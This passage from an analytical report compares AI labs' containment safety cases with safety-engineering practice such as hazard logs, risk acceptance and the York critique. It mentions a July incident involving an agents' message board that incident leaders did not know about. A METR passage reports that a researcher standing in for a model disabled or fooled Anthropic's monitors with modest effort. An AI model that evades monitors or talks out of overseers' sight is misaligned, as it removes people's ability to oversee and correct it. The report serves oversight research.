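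### Measured against established safety practice

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, of the University of York, wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments* before OpenAI's guidelines appeared. They mainly object that safety cases for frontier AI tend to argue, at the end of development, that a model is safe to release because nobody found a problem with it. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its design, and the tests are only one step in the argument for its safety.

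OpenAI's guidelines do better than that, since they concern choices made during training, such as which tasks to include and what graders reward. But they cover only one part of training, and the York paper also warns against separate safety cases for separate phases, because decisions in one phase affect the others. This is a real danger for containment, because a model that OpenAI trained offline may later, as an internal tool, have access to the internet, Slack and code repositories. The claim "There is no route to the internet" is then false by design, and the safety case depends entirely on evidence about the model's behaviour. The safety review between stages helps only if reviewers notice which assumptions no longer hold.

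The paper also criticises the template by Goemans and colleagues for attaching evidence directly to a claim, with no argument for why the evidence supports it. A list of good practices can have the same fault. For instance, write-once storage is evidence that nobody altered a transcript only if there is also reason to believe the agent couldn't reach the storage's controls. OpenAI is still working on a framework to codify its practices, and it could require authors to write out such reasons.

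Established industries also keep hazard logs, which list each known hazard and can be linked to the actions that should reduce it. A hazard log might have helped OpenAI in July, when its incident leaders didn't know about the agents' message board, although other staff had seen the messages in May. The September guidelines cover investigating misalignment incidents, and those investigations could supply entries for such a log.

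Some risk always remains, and a named risk owner has to decide whether to accept it. Under the British test, the risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner may stop reducing it only when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A containment case would need to record how likely an escape still is, who accepted that risk, and why they judged further measures unreasonable.

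A safety case can also become "paper safety", a formality that approves what people already wanted to do. Greenblatt, one of the July investigators, has objected that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The York paper replies that a good safety case does collect evidence, throughout development. Control Room could push OpenAI toward paper safety or away from it. Reviewers have real power because researchers can't run agents without an approved case, but research jobs change so often that staff may copy old cases to get new approvals.

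Other industries also have common standards from which engineers derive specific safety requirements, and frontier AI mostly lacks them. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi writes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. He thinks the September guidelines would be a big improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but doesn't know whether they would be enough.

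### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic's plan for an "affirmative case" that would identify the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them. Google DeepMind planned for internal bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, to approve a response once a model reached an alert threshold. These plans commit the companies to making and reviewing arguments, but don't specify which barriers will contain the model.

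METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) gives more specific evidence about Anthropic's monitoring. A METR researcher spent weeks inside the company, acting in place of an AI model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR still concluded that this would be very hard for the models of the time, because the monitors would almost immediately have caught the researcher's notes and brainstorming if they had been able to read them. That conclusion depends on models continuing to plan in text that monitors can read, so it needs review with each new model.

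Anthropic has also named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and says that such evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, which is more than OpenAI's assessors get. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.
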